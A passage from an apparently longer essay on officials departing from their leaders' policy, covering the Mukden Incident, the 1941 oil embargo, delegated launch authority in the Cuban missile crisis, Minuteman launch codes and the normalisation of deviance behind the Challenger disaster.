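Japan had kept troops in southern Manchuria, in north-eastern China, since its victory over Russia in 1905. By 1931 this force, the Kwantung Army, had about 10,400 men, who guarded a leased territory and a railway. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese ruler of Manchuria, had about 250,000 troops. The Japanese prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, and his foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, wanted to keep things as they were, and their policy was to settle disputes by negotiation and stay out of China's internal affairs.

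Two staff officers of the Kwantung Army, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted all of Manchuria. Ishiwara expected an apocalyptic war between Japan and the West, and thought Japan would need Manchuria's raw materials to fight it. Planning began in earnest in July 1929, according to *Inadvertent Expansion* by the political scientist Nicholas Anderson (2025). In May 1931 Ishiwara said that the army could use a plot to create an occasion for war and "force the nation to go along".

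Rumours of the plot reached Tokyo in August. On 11 September Emperor Hirohito questioned the war minister, General Minami Jiro, about army discipline. On 15 September the consul general in Mukden warned that the Kwantung Army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions. The War Ministry sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to stop any plot, but an accomplice at army headquarters cabled the plotters a warning. They moved their attack from 27 September to the 18th, the day Tatekawa was due to arrive. Itagaki sent him to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

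At 10:20 that evening a bomb went off on the Japanese railway north of Mukden. A Kwantung Army lieutenant had planted it so that the army could blame Zhang's troops. A Japanese battalion then attacked a barracks that held as many as 10,000 Chinese soldiers. Zhang had ordered his men not to use force against the Japanese, and the attackers took the barracks within hours, suffering only 24 casualties.

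The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. Minami passed the order on at six in the evening, by which time the Kwantung Army held Mukden and Changchun, a railway terminus to the north. By 21 September it had also taken Kirin, a city about 100 kilometres from Changchun, after sending agents to stir up unrest there as a pretext. On 23 September the cabinet ordered the army to stay out of northern Manchuria. For a while the cabinet refused to let the army into Harbin, but the army took Tsitsihar in the north in November and Harbin in February 1932. Japan's puppet state of Manchukuo came into being on 1 March.

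The cabinet had very little leverage over the officers. Under the constitution the army answered to the emperor rather than to the cabinet, and a war minister could bring a government down by resigning. Most of the news from Manchuria came from the army, and newspapers and the public were delighted with the conquest. A secret society of officers attempted a coup in March 1931 and another in October, and the October plan included killing Wakatsuki and Shidehara. There were also rumours that the Kwantung Army would break away from Japan. The cabinet's best arguments for holding back weakened when the Soviet intervention and economic sanctions it had feared did not come.

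Wakatsuki told a court secretary that he was "quite powerless to restrain the military". His government fell in December. The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was more willing to expand in Manchuria but wanted to restore discipline. In February he wrote to a senior army official that officers might get used to acting on their own and having their superiors approve it afterwards. Young officers murdered Inukai in May. Ishiwara received a decoration and an early promotion to colonel, and Itagaki later served as war minister.

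The failure here was in punishment, not detection. Tokyo had a clear warning three days before the attack, but its response only made the plotters hurry. Ishiwara and Itagaki could reasonably hope that success would protect them, and the state eventually rewarded them. It is less clear what they hoped to gain. *Planning for War*, an essay on Japan's elite staff officers, raises the possibility that they wanted war because it brought promotions. Conviction seems enough to explain Ishiwara's actions, since he had made it his mission to prepare Japan for a war with the West.

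Some writers doubt that the plot was so far outside official control. Alexander, in *Japan Begins the March to Disaster*, thinks Minami probably knew about it and approved. In Nicholas Anderson's account, Minami sympathised with the army but felt bound by the wishes of the cabinet and the emperor. If Alexander is right, the deviation went higher than a few staff officers, but it was still a deviation, because a war minister had no right to set aside the cabinet's policy on his own.

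### The oil embargo of 1941

Ten years later a few American officials cut off American oil to Japan by withholding permits. Japan bought roughly 70 per cent of its imported oil from the United States in the late 1930s. In July 1941, as Japan moved to occupy southern French Indochina, President Roosevelt's cabinet agreed to freeze Japanese funds in America. Roosevelt did not want to stop the oil at once, and told the cabinet on 18 July that Japan might respond by attacking the oil-rich Dutch East Indies, which could lead to war across the whole Pacific. According to one cabinet member's diary, he said on 24 July that he wanted a rope round Japan's neck but did not want to pull it tight yet.

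After the freeze, a Japanese buyer needed the export control office to license the oil and the Foreign Funds Control Committee to release the money to pay for it. Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State, sat on this committee with one official from the Treasury and one from the Justice Department. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Acheson dominated the committee and wanted a "bullet-proof freeze", which he claimed would not provoke war.

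The best evidence of Roosevelt's policy is a letter of 31 July, *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*. Sumner Welles was running the State Department while the Secretary, Cordell Hull, was away. He recommended limiting oil exports to the amounts normal in 1935–36 and banning the grades that could become aviation fuel. He also told Roosevelt that the committee was holding all Japanese applications "without action" for the time being, and that it would continue to hold those for oil and later grant licences in line with the export rules. Roosevelt wrote "SW OK. FDR" on the letter.

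The export rules came out the next day, but the committee still released no money. An Jae-ik's *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (2024), a Korean study of how the freeze became an embargo, traces the committee's decisions. On 5 August its members agreed to refuse applications for goods that needed an export licence. On 16 August Acheson reported to Welles that Japan had applied for $2.1 million worth of oil. Only $180,000 worth had an export licence, and Acheson was blocking even that by not releasing the money. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador complained to Roosevelt, who answered that Japan could have oil up to its quota but took no further action.

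Historians disagree about how oil rationing became an embargo. Irvine Anderson, writing in 1975, argued that the leaders meant the oil to continue but a "bureaucratic tangle" among their officials prevented it. Jonathan Utley agreed about what the leaders wanted but held Acheson responsible. According to Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026), a blog post that draws on Utley, Hull and Welles were away on holiday and unaware of what Acheson was doing, while Roosevelt probably knew and let him carry on.

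An Jae-ik argues that Roosevelt and Hull tacitly supported the embargo. He doubts that a president who had just named oil as a possible cause of war would leave a mistake about it uncorrected. He also notes that an embargo could work only if Britain and the Dutch joined, and that American officials consulted both closely over about two months.

The documents suggest that Welles knew about the stoppage. He wrote the letter of 31 July and was sent Acheson's report of 16 August. Acheson also did not begin the stoppage by himself. He told the committee on 29 July that Welles thought it best to take no action on Japanese applications until the following week. George Luthringer, a State Department official, then proposed a two-week halt, followed by a limited trade of silk for oil. At this stage the committee was acting within its orders.

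Acheson's conduct in August is harder to judge. An Jae-ik relies on Roosevelt's remark on 24 July that officials applying the freeze could change the policy from day to day without a new order. If that permission still held, Acheson may have broken no rule. But the later and more specific letter of 31 July says the committee will eventually follow the export rules. Acheson therefore seems to have gone beyond what Roosevelt had approved when he refused to release money for oil that was already licensed, although Welles had set no date for the committee to start following those rules.

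Roosevelt's silence after 28 August could mean that he wanted an embargo without announcing one. He may also have decided that the danger was smaller than he had feared. Japan had not attacked, and on 8 August it had proposed a summit meeting. A State Department memorandum had also described Japan as less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Indies. After the ambassador's complaint, Roosevelt knew that the oil had stopped, so he was tolerating the embargo from then on, but it remains unproven whether he had chosen it earlier.

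The Japanese army began to fear that the country would run out of resources. In an address of 12 September, held by the Japanese archive JACAR, the war minister told students to economise because fuel was short. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. An Jae-ik doubts that diplomacy could have settled Japan's differences with the United States in any case.

Acheson was in a much more comfortable position than Ishiwara. He could enforce an embargo by leaving applications unapproved, which attracted less attention than the railway explosion Ishiwara planned. For part of August, Roosevelt and Welles were at a conference off Newfoundland and Hull was on holiday in West Virginia, so nobody senior was watching closely. Acheson did not suffer for it afterwards, and he became Secretary of State in 1949.

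### How often capitals accept what they did not order

Manchuria is one of 258 cases in Nicholas Anderson's data on territorial expansion by great powers between 1816 and 2014. Anderson included a case if a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure and meant to keep it. He coded the acquisition as intentional if the head of government or a responsible minister had ordered or approved it in advance, and as "inadvertent" if one primary source or at least two secondary sources indicated that no such leader had.

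*Inadvertent Expansion* lists 55 of the 251 cases Anderson could classify (22 per cent) as unauthorised. Britain accounts for 20, France for 19 and Russia for seven. Germany and Japan have four each, and the United States has one, the invasion of Florida in 1818.

He explains these cases with an agency theory like Feaver's, but puts more weight on where officials are posted. An official on a frontier is responsible for a small area and sees its dangers and opportunities every day. Ministers in the capital, to whom the frontier seems far away, also have to think about other great powers, the budget and the next election. The two can therefore want different things even if both are loyal. Distance also makes it hard for ministers to intervene. When a Russian explorer annexed the Amur region in 1850, a reply to a message from St Petersburg took at least five months.

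The data fit this account fairly well. Where the territory had a telegraph station, 8 per cent of acquisitions were unauthorised, compared with 38 per cent where it had none. After Anderson allowed for the year, the distance from the capital and several other factors, a telegraph station still lowered the probability that an acquisition was unauthorised by about 23 percentage points. But ten of the 55 unauthorised acquisitions happened in places with a telegraph, because officers can ignore an order even when it reaches them quickly, as they did in Manchuria.

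Governments had several reasons to keep territory they had not asked for. By the time they heard of a conquest, most of the money had been spent and most of the lives lost. Politicians and newspapers often sided with the men who had seized the land, and leaders worried that giving it back would make them look weak. The men carrying out these conquests knew this and took advantage of it. *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts how Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his expedition into what became Rhodesia, so that the British government would feel obliged to rescue them if anything went wrong.

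The main reason for refusing was the danger of a clash with a strong state or of economic isolation. In September 1919 the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio and a band of disgruntled Italian soldiers seized the Adriatic port of Fiume. The Italian government wanted the city but had hoped to get it by negotiation. Many Italians supported D'Annunzio, but Italy's wartime allies would not accept the seizure, and in November 1920 Rome signed a treaty that made Fiume a free state.

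The 22 per cent is a share of successful acquisitions, because Anderson left out failed attempts, which historians seldom record. It therefore does not measure how often officials disobeyed or how often capitals gave in. Capitals would have accepted half of what their agents offered if they refused another 55 attempts, but only about a tenth if they refused 500. The omission also makes it harder to explain Anderson's finding that unauthorised acquisitions were rarer where the geopolitical risk was high, since agents may have avoided risky places or may have gone in and had their gains refused. Anderson may well have missed some unauthorised acquisitions too, because governments had reason to hide that they had lost control.

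### When the subunit is right

Ishiwara and Acheson both thought their leaders' policy was mistaken, and officials who think so are sometimes right. At the battle of Copenhagen in 1801, Horatio Nelson ignored his admiral's signal to break off the fight, and won. (Some historians think the signal only gave him permission to withdraw, in which case he did not disobey.) Even Ishiwara was right, for a time, that the Soviet Union would not intervene and that the other powers would do little. Officials on the spot often know things their leaders do not, which is usually why the leaders gave them the job.

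The agency condition does not distinguish good deviations from bad ones. Harsher penalties or closer monitoring deter the officer who would have prevented a disaster as well as the one who would have caused one. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva criticizes the classic writing on civilian and military leaders, including Feaver's, for concentrating on ensuring civilian control. The criticism is reasonable, because an army can obey perfectly and still lose a war if its orders are bad.

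Feaver answers that in a democracy civilians have "a right to be wrong". Officers may advise against a policy, but the voters did not choose them to decide it. There is also a practical argument for obedience when the stakes are high. Suppose a subunit is right in six out of ten disagreements with its leaders, and that acting on its own judgement gains the organisation 10 units when it is right and loses 30 when it is wrong. The average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, a loss of 6. The subunit has better judgement than its leaders but still does harm by acting on it, because each mistake loses three times what a success gains. If the gains and losses were reversed, disobedience would help on average, so the argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A local official may be unable to see that harm. The risk of isolating Japan from the rest of the world looked smaller from Mukden than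 it did from Tokyo.

People also change their minds about policies they once resisted. Powell had come to support letting gay people serve openly by 2010, the year Congress repealed the ban.

A subunit that disagrees with its leaders can usually tell them before it acts, which gives them a chance to show that it has missed something. Ishiwara and Itagaki hid their plan and brought the attack forward when Tokyo sent someone to stop it. Acheson at least told Welles in writing in mid-August that he was holding up the oil, and Welles could have ordered him to let it through.

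## Authority handed down before the crisis

Acheson could ask Welles at any time what to do about the oil, but a submarine captain under water or an officer with missiles on the way may have nobody to ask. Leaders who foresee this can delegate authority, which means giving a subunit permission in advance to act under set conditions without asking again.

Suppose the head of safety at the cooker firm is about to take a long flight. She tells the warehouse manager that if a customer reports a faulty lid while she is in the air, he may send a replacement without a review. That afternoon a retailer reports 4,000 faulty lids, and the only replacements in stock are untested lids from a new supplier. Her words seem to cover the case, but she was thinking of one customer and an ordinary lid, and would probably have said no. The manager has to apply a permission she gave for a different situation,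 and he can't ask what she meant because she is on the flight that led her to delegate.

### Always and never

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, leaders want nuclear weapons to always detonate when someone with authority orders it, and never to detonate by accident or without authority. Either failure could be catastrophic, and a precaution against one tends to make the other more likely, so specialists call this the always/never dilemma.

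Suppose two officers control a missile. Each carries out a genuine order 95 per cent of the time, and each has a 1 per cent chance of acting without one. If both must turn a key, they launch when ordered about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and the chance of a launch without an order is one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If either can launch alone, the missile is launched when ordered 99.75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.05²), but the chance of a launch without an order rises to about one in 50 (1 − 0.99²). This assumes the officers act independently, which is doubtful for two people in the same bunker. Better training could improve both results, but for any given pair of officers, requiring both keys reduces the risk of a launch without an order and increases the risk that a genuine order is not carried out.

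The United States faced the same problem with its bombers. In the 1950s and 1960s it kept some of them in the air day and night with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The constant flights led to accidents. In 1961 one bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. The flights ended in 1968, the day after another armed bomber crashed in Greenland.

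In *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (2014) writes that declassified American studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and cut off the means of sending orders. Successive presidents therefore gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Blair writes that the Soviet Union would not delegate in this way, and instead dug deep bunkers and built a system to automate retaliation.

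The use of such authority should not be judged by how things turned out. In September 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The procedure required the duty officer to report an attack, but he reported a false alarm before he knew that it was one. He was right, and he may have prevented a disaster, but he still departed from the procedure. The same standard has to apply to officers whose decisions look worse in hindsight.

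### Major Anderson's U-2

On 27 October 1962, the day before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, Soviet officers there shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the decision in Air & Space Forces Magazine, largely from the officers' recollections.

The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, had forbidden his troops to shoot at American planes without his direct order. On the evening of 26 October, expecting an air raid, he told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck Soviet sites, and Moscow approved. At about eight the next morning, when rain had made a raid less likely, he ordered his men to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly.

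About an hour later, Soviet radar picked up the U-2. It photographed missile sites as it crossed the island and passed over the American base at Guantánamo. Commanders of the anti-aircraft regiments pressed for permission to fire. Pliev, who had kidney disease and had not slept, had gone to rest. His deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, was on duty at headquarters, where another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, joined him at about ten. Grechko worried that the photographs would be in Washington within hours. Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016) adds that the plane had flown over a battery of Soviet cruise missiles near Guantánamo. Both generals knew about Pliev's ban but could not reach him. Grechko decided to fire and, as Garbuz remembered it, added, "I guess we'll both answer for it."

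Kennedy learned of the shooting that day, when McNamara interrupted an ExCom meeting to announce it. The president called it an escalation and asked how it fitted with the message he had received from Khrushchev the night before. McNamara did not know. They were treating the missile launch as Khrushchev's decision, which is the assumption Allison warned against.

Khrushchev had not ordered the plane shot down. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, reported the incident to him at 10:45 the next morning, Moscow time, more than sixteen hours after the plane came down. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), which contained the report, explained that the aim was to keep the photographs out of American hands, but did not identify who had given the order or state whether he had the authority to give it. An aide recalled that Khrushchev was seriously alarmed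 to learn that a middle-ranking commander had ordered the shot.

Plokhy says that the officers broke explicit orders from Moscow. The telegrams are less clear. At four that afternoon, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told Pliev, code-named PAVLOV, that he had been "too hasty", since an agreement was emerging. This reads more like criticism of poor judgement than of disobedience. At half past six, Malinovsky (1962) grounded Pliev's fighters "in addition to the order not to use S-75s", the type of missile that had hit the U-2. He did not say when he had given the order about the missiles, and it may have come after the U-2 was shot down.

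Pliev's own ban is better evidence. Garbuz admitted that he and Grechko knew of it, and he had little reason to invent a rule that he had helped to break. The exception for an attack did not apply, because the plane was taking photographs. On this evidence the shooting was disobedience, though Grechko was in charge of air defence and may have felt that the decision had passed to him. The ban required Pliev's men to ask him, and he seems to have left no instructions for when they could not.

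### Submarine B-59

The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive calls this deployment reckless and describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on board. On 27 October the US Navy, which was hunting the submarine B-59, dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface.

Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the procedure for using signal charges, and an American notice set out how submarines near Cuba should surface and identify themselves. The crews who dropped the charges were therefore using discretion they had been given. The Americans may also have used gunfire. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59 when it surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. He later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, destroyers cutting across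 the bow and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon. If airmen did fire past the submarine, they would have needed separate permission, because a procedure for signal charges does not obviously cover gunfire.

Accounts differ on how close the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came to using the nuclear torpedo. The story became public in 1995, when a journalist published an account based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a fuller version in 2012. He said Savitsky came up to the conning tower, thought war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be readied. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back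 and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Arkhipov's own account, given at a conference in Moscow in 1997, is more guarded. The National Security Archive (2022), which published it in English, notes that he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to the journalist's headline and did not mention his own role. He said the captain was blinded and could not understand what was happening, but that within a couple of minutes it became clear the plane was firing past the boat. He allowed that the captain could have dived on instinct, and that nobody would then have stopped to ask whether the Americans were shooting at them.

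Both sides of the dispute rely on imperfect witnesses. The men who report an order to prepare the torpedo did not hear the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he saw the story as part of a plot to defame Soviet military leaders, which gave him a reason to play it down. Savitsky had died before the conference. Two other officers from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, so he probably did, but it is much less certain that he would have fired it. In another well-known version, which Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire and Arkhipov voted no, but the Archive's account includes no vote.

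Savitsky's authority is as hard to establish as his intentions. According to the Archive, a captain could certainly use his weapons in war, but the Russian records of the submarine deployment, which might show whether the nuclear torpedo required a further order, are still classified. Even if it did not, Savitsky could use it only if a war had started, and he had no quick way of checking that. His conduct therefore falls under ambiguity. Since nobody fired, he deviated from policy only if calling for the torpedo was itself forbidden.

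The Americans did not know about the danger at the time. In a report drafted for their superiors in Moscow in December 1962, the submarine commanders complained about the American pursuit but did not mention the incident on B-59. Kennedy died in 1963 and Khrushchev in 1971, before the story became public.

### General Power's message

At 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the blockade began, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, moved his forces to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for general war. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with Armageddon*, calls it the only time American forces have gone so high. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* attributes the alert to the Kennedy administration, though Sherwin's wording could suggest that Power chose it himself.

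Power then addressed all his bomber and missile wings by voice, without code, so anyone listening could understand him. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, wrote that Power's superiors had ordered a full alert without telling him how to announce it, and that he decided on his own to "rub it in". Garthoff heard this soon after the crisis from George Keegan, an intelligence officer who said he had been present. But Sagan found that Power used the uncoded message to urge his crews to be cautious. Power may have spoken in plain language so that every crew would understand him, so that the Russians would hear him, or for both reasons.

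If Garthoff is right that nobody had told Power how to carry out the order, sending the message uncoded was permitted discretion. A standing rule that such messages had to be in code would change that conclusion, but neither Garthoff nor Sagan is known to have cited one. It is unclear when, or whether, Kennedy heard about the message. Plokhy writes that the alert convinced Khrushchev that an American attack was coming and softened his position. That may have helped Kennedy, but it doesn't affect whether Power was allowed to send the message uncoded.

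Power's authority to start a nuclear war was much less clear. President Eisenhower had signed letters allowing certain commanders to launch if they could not reach the president. Kennedy's advisers thought these letters were likely to lead to an unauthorised launch and recommended ending the arrangement. According to Blair, Kennedy worried that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing at the Defense Department, so he neither revoked the letters nor signed new ones. Power was certain that he could send the launch order if he lost contact with Kennedy. If he had done so, he could have cited Eisenhower's letter, but his critics could have replied that Kennedy never renewed it.

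### Coded locks and the eight zeros

A leader who does not want to rely on a subordinate's interpretation of a rule can add a lock. Nuclear weapons can have a permissive action link, a lock that, according to War on the Rocks, keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. An officer who has the weapon but not the code cannot use it, whatever he believes about his orders.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The device was first called a "prohibited action link", but officials later renamed it a "permissive action link". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Bellovin says that those the locks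 were meant to stop included enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and America's allies, and that the allies were the original concern.

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that the locks on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, were of little use because everyone knew the combination. McNamara had told him that he had personally seen to it that the missiles had locks. When Blair replied that Strategic Air Command had set them all to zeros, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*). He recalled that crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. He thought Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one.

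Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force had told Congress its crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) answered with documents. The technical manual in force in 1973 said that the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. In 1977 Strategic Air Command fitted new panels, after which crews had to enter a code sent with the launch order. According to the command's history for that year, it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, so it first had to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and with it the crew's "independent launch capability".

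That passage supports Blair's main point, because the command could not have removed a code that was not there. The denial might be true in a narrow sense if the Air Force's definition of a code excluded a row of zeros that nobody had to enter. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confuses permissive action links with other systems for controlling use. The Minuteman panel did work differently, since it controlled whether the missile would accept a launch command, not whether the warhead would arm. But that difference does not affect the claim that a crew before 1977 had everything it needed to launch.

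It is harder to say whether the zeros departed from stated policy. Kennedy's order of June 1962, reproduced in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, is titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", so it may not have covered the Minutemen, which were in the United States. Blair argued that the Air Force violated the spirit of the order. McNamara recalled some forty years later that he had insisted on working locks, which suggests that he gave a separate instruction for the Minuteman. If he did, setting the locks to zeros defied it.

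### Making delegation safer

Narrow conditions leave less to interpret. On 22 October 1962 Moscow ordered Pliev to repel any American landing with all his forces except the strategic missiles and the nuclear warheads, which Malinovsky identified by the names of the officers in charge of them. Pliev therefore knew which weapons were excluded without having to judge how serious a landing was. But an officer in a situation the order does not cover has to ask and wait, and narrow conditions only work if people respect them. Grechko was not willing to wait for Pliev to wake up, because the U-2 would have flown home with its photographs.

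An expiry date forces leaders to decide again whether to grant a permission. If Eisenhower's letters had lapsed when he left office, Kennedy would have had to sign new ones or leave his commanders without the authority. Either choice would have been clearer than what he did. But a permission can lapse at the wrong moment. If it lasts a day and an attack cuts the lines to the capital after 23 hours, the commander has an hour to use it, and then no authority to act until someone restores contact. Longer permissions reduce this danger, but circumstances are more likely to change before they expire.

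A duty to report barely slows an officer down if he can act first. The report cannot undo what he has done, but it lets his leaders disown the act or stop him from repeating it. If Khrushchev had known within minutes that a deputy in Cuba had ordered the shot, he could have told Kennedy while the ExCom was still trying to work out what it meant. Even a late report may be dangerous for a submarine in hiding, because a radio message can give away its position.

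Reporting before acting is safer but slower. Blair writes that in the 1990s Pentagon investigators found that hackers might be able to take over a transmitter that sends launch orders to American submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not make this change for its Minuteman crews, because it might lose the missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could reach Washington in about six minutes, and land-based missiles take about two minutes to fire once the order arrives. That leaves about four minutes to detect the attack, reach the president and make a decision, and a three-minute check would use up most of that time.

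## Small departures that become normal

Eisenhower deliberately gave his commanders permission in his letters. People can also come to treat something as permitted without anyone deciding to allow it, because they have done it several times and nothing bad has happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated warning signs.

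Suppose the safety office at the cooker firm expects lid seals to come through a test unmarked. One seal comes out with a scorch mark 1 millimetre deep, but the lid holds. The office examines the seal, decides there is plenty of rubber left, and writes in the file that marks of up to 1 millimetre are acceptable. The next mark is 1.2 millimetres deep. This is far from the unmarked seal the designers expected, but it is only slightly over the limit in the file and the lid holds again, so the office raises the limit.

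If each new limit is a fifth higher than the last, the limit in millimetres after n rounds is

1.2^n.

After six rounds it is almost 3 millimetres. Nobody at the first meeting would have agreed to that, although each approved change was a fifth or less.

### The seals on the space shuttle

Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The joints between segments were called "field joints", and there was a similar joint at the nozzle. At each joint, a rubber O-ring kept the hot gas in, with a second O-ring behind it as a backup.

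The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote in its 1986 report that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints. The commission then traced what they did when this happened.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
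| December 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, and headquarters waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings | Thiokol calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches, and flights continued |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring in a field joint and heated the backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
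| June 1985 | A nozzle ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" and then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision had some engineering support. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held the pressure, so Thiokol reasoned that a ring could lose the maximum of 0.090 inches and still work. The margin was only about 5 per cent, but NASA now had a limit to compare the next flight's damage with. At each review, reviewers then asked whether the damage was within that limit, and no longer asked why the gas was damaging a part it was never supposed to reach.

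The ring examined in June 1985 had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum had been calculated for a ring that had sealed, and this one had not. Engineers checked the seals before launch by forcing air into the joint. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty that protected the rings from heat could hide a faulty ring, so they would use 200 in future. But the test blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. When NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and at 200 it was 88 per cent. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission that they had known the test could do this.

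Commissioner Hotz suggested to Mulloy that NASA had accepted more erosion for flight as the erosion got worse. When the damage exceeded the expected maximum, NASA had decided it could tolerate that too. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that had failed to seal.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol and Marshall held a teleconference about the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers had found in bench tests that cold rubber was slow to spring back. At 75°F a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past a primary ring on that flight. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F.

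The Marshall managers challenged the evidence because rings had been damaged on warm days too. Thiokol asked for a break. During the break, one of its senior managers told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching, though its engineers still opposed it. According to the Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The joints were at about 31°F the next morning.

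The managers had compared only the flights on which rings were damaged, and those had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees, with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66 or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

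(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21),

or about one in 300.

The evidence was less clear than this suggests. If one also counts the nozzle joints, which the Commission's flight table includes, ten of the twenty warmer flights had some damage, and the chance rises to about one in eleven. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the test pressure on the field joints, so a sceptic could have blamed the air test rather than the cold. But only two of the eleven warmer flights after that change had damaged field joints. A chart of field-joint damage against temperature for all the flights would have shown the pattern, but apparently nobody on the call had drawn one.

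### Did the managers break the rules?

Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had broken rules. She looked closely at the three most controversial apparent violations. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says these were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". At NASA a "waiver" was a formal procedure, with paperwork and signatures, but the commissioners had taken the word to mean that managers were casually setting a requirement aside.

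In 1977, NASA required the shuttle's systems to be able to survive one failure. Once Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal, the joint no longer met that requirement, but the waiver of March 1983 let it fly anyway. The procedures permitted this exception, as they did Mulloy's later waivers of the launch constraint, which he had the authority to grant. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, describes her conclusion as a mistake that people made by conforming to norms rather than by breaking them. An auditor who checked each launch decision against the procedures would have found most of them in order, even though the amount of damage considered acceptable had changed.

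Some of the deviations were ordinary breaches of the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the managers there apparently never learned of this one. Five days before the launch, staff also marked the erosion problem as closed in the tracking system. Mulloy said this was a mistake, but it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item at the final review. These lapses deprived senior officials of information they might have acted on.

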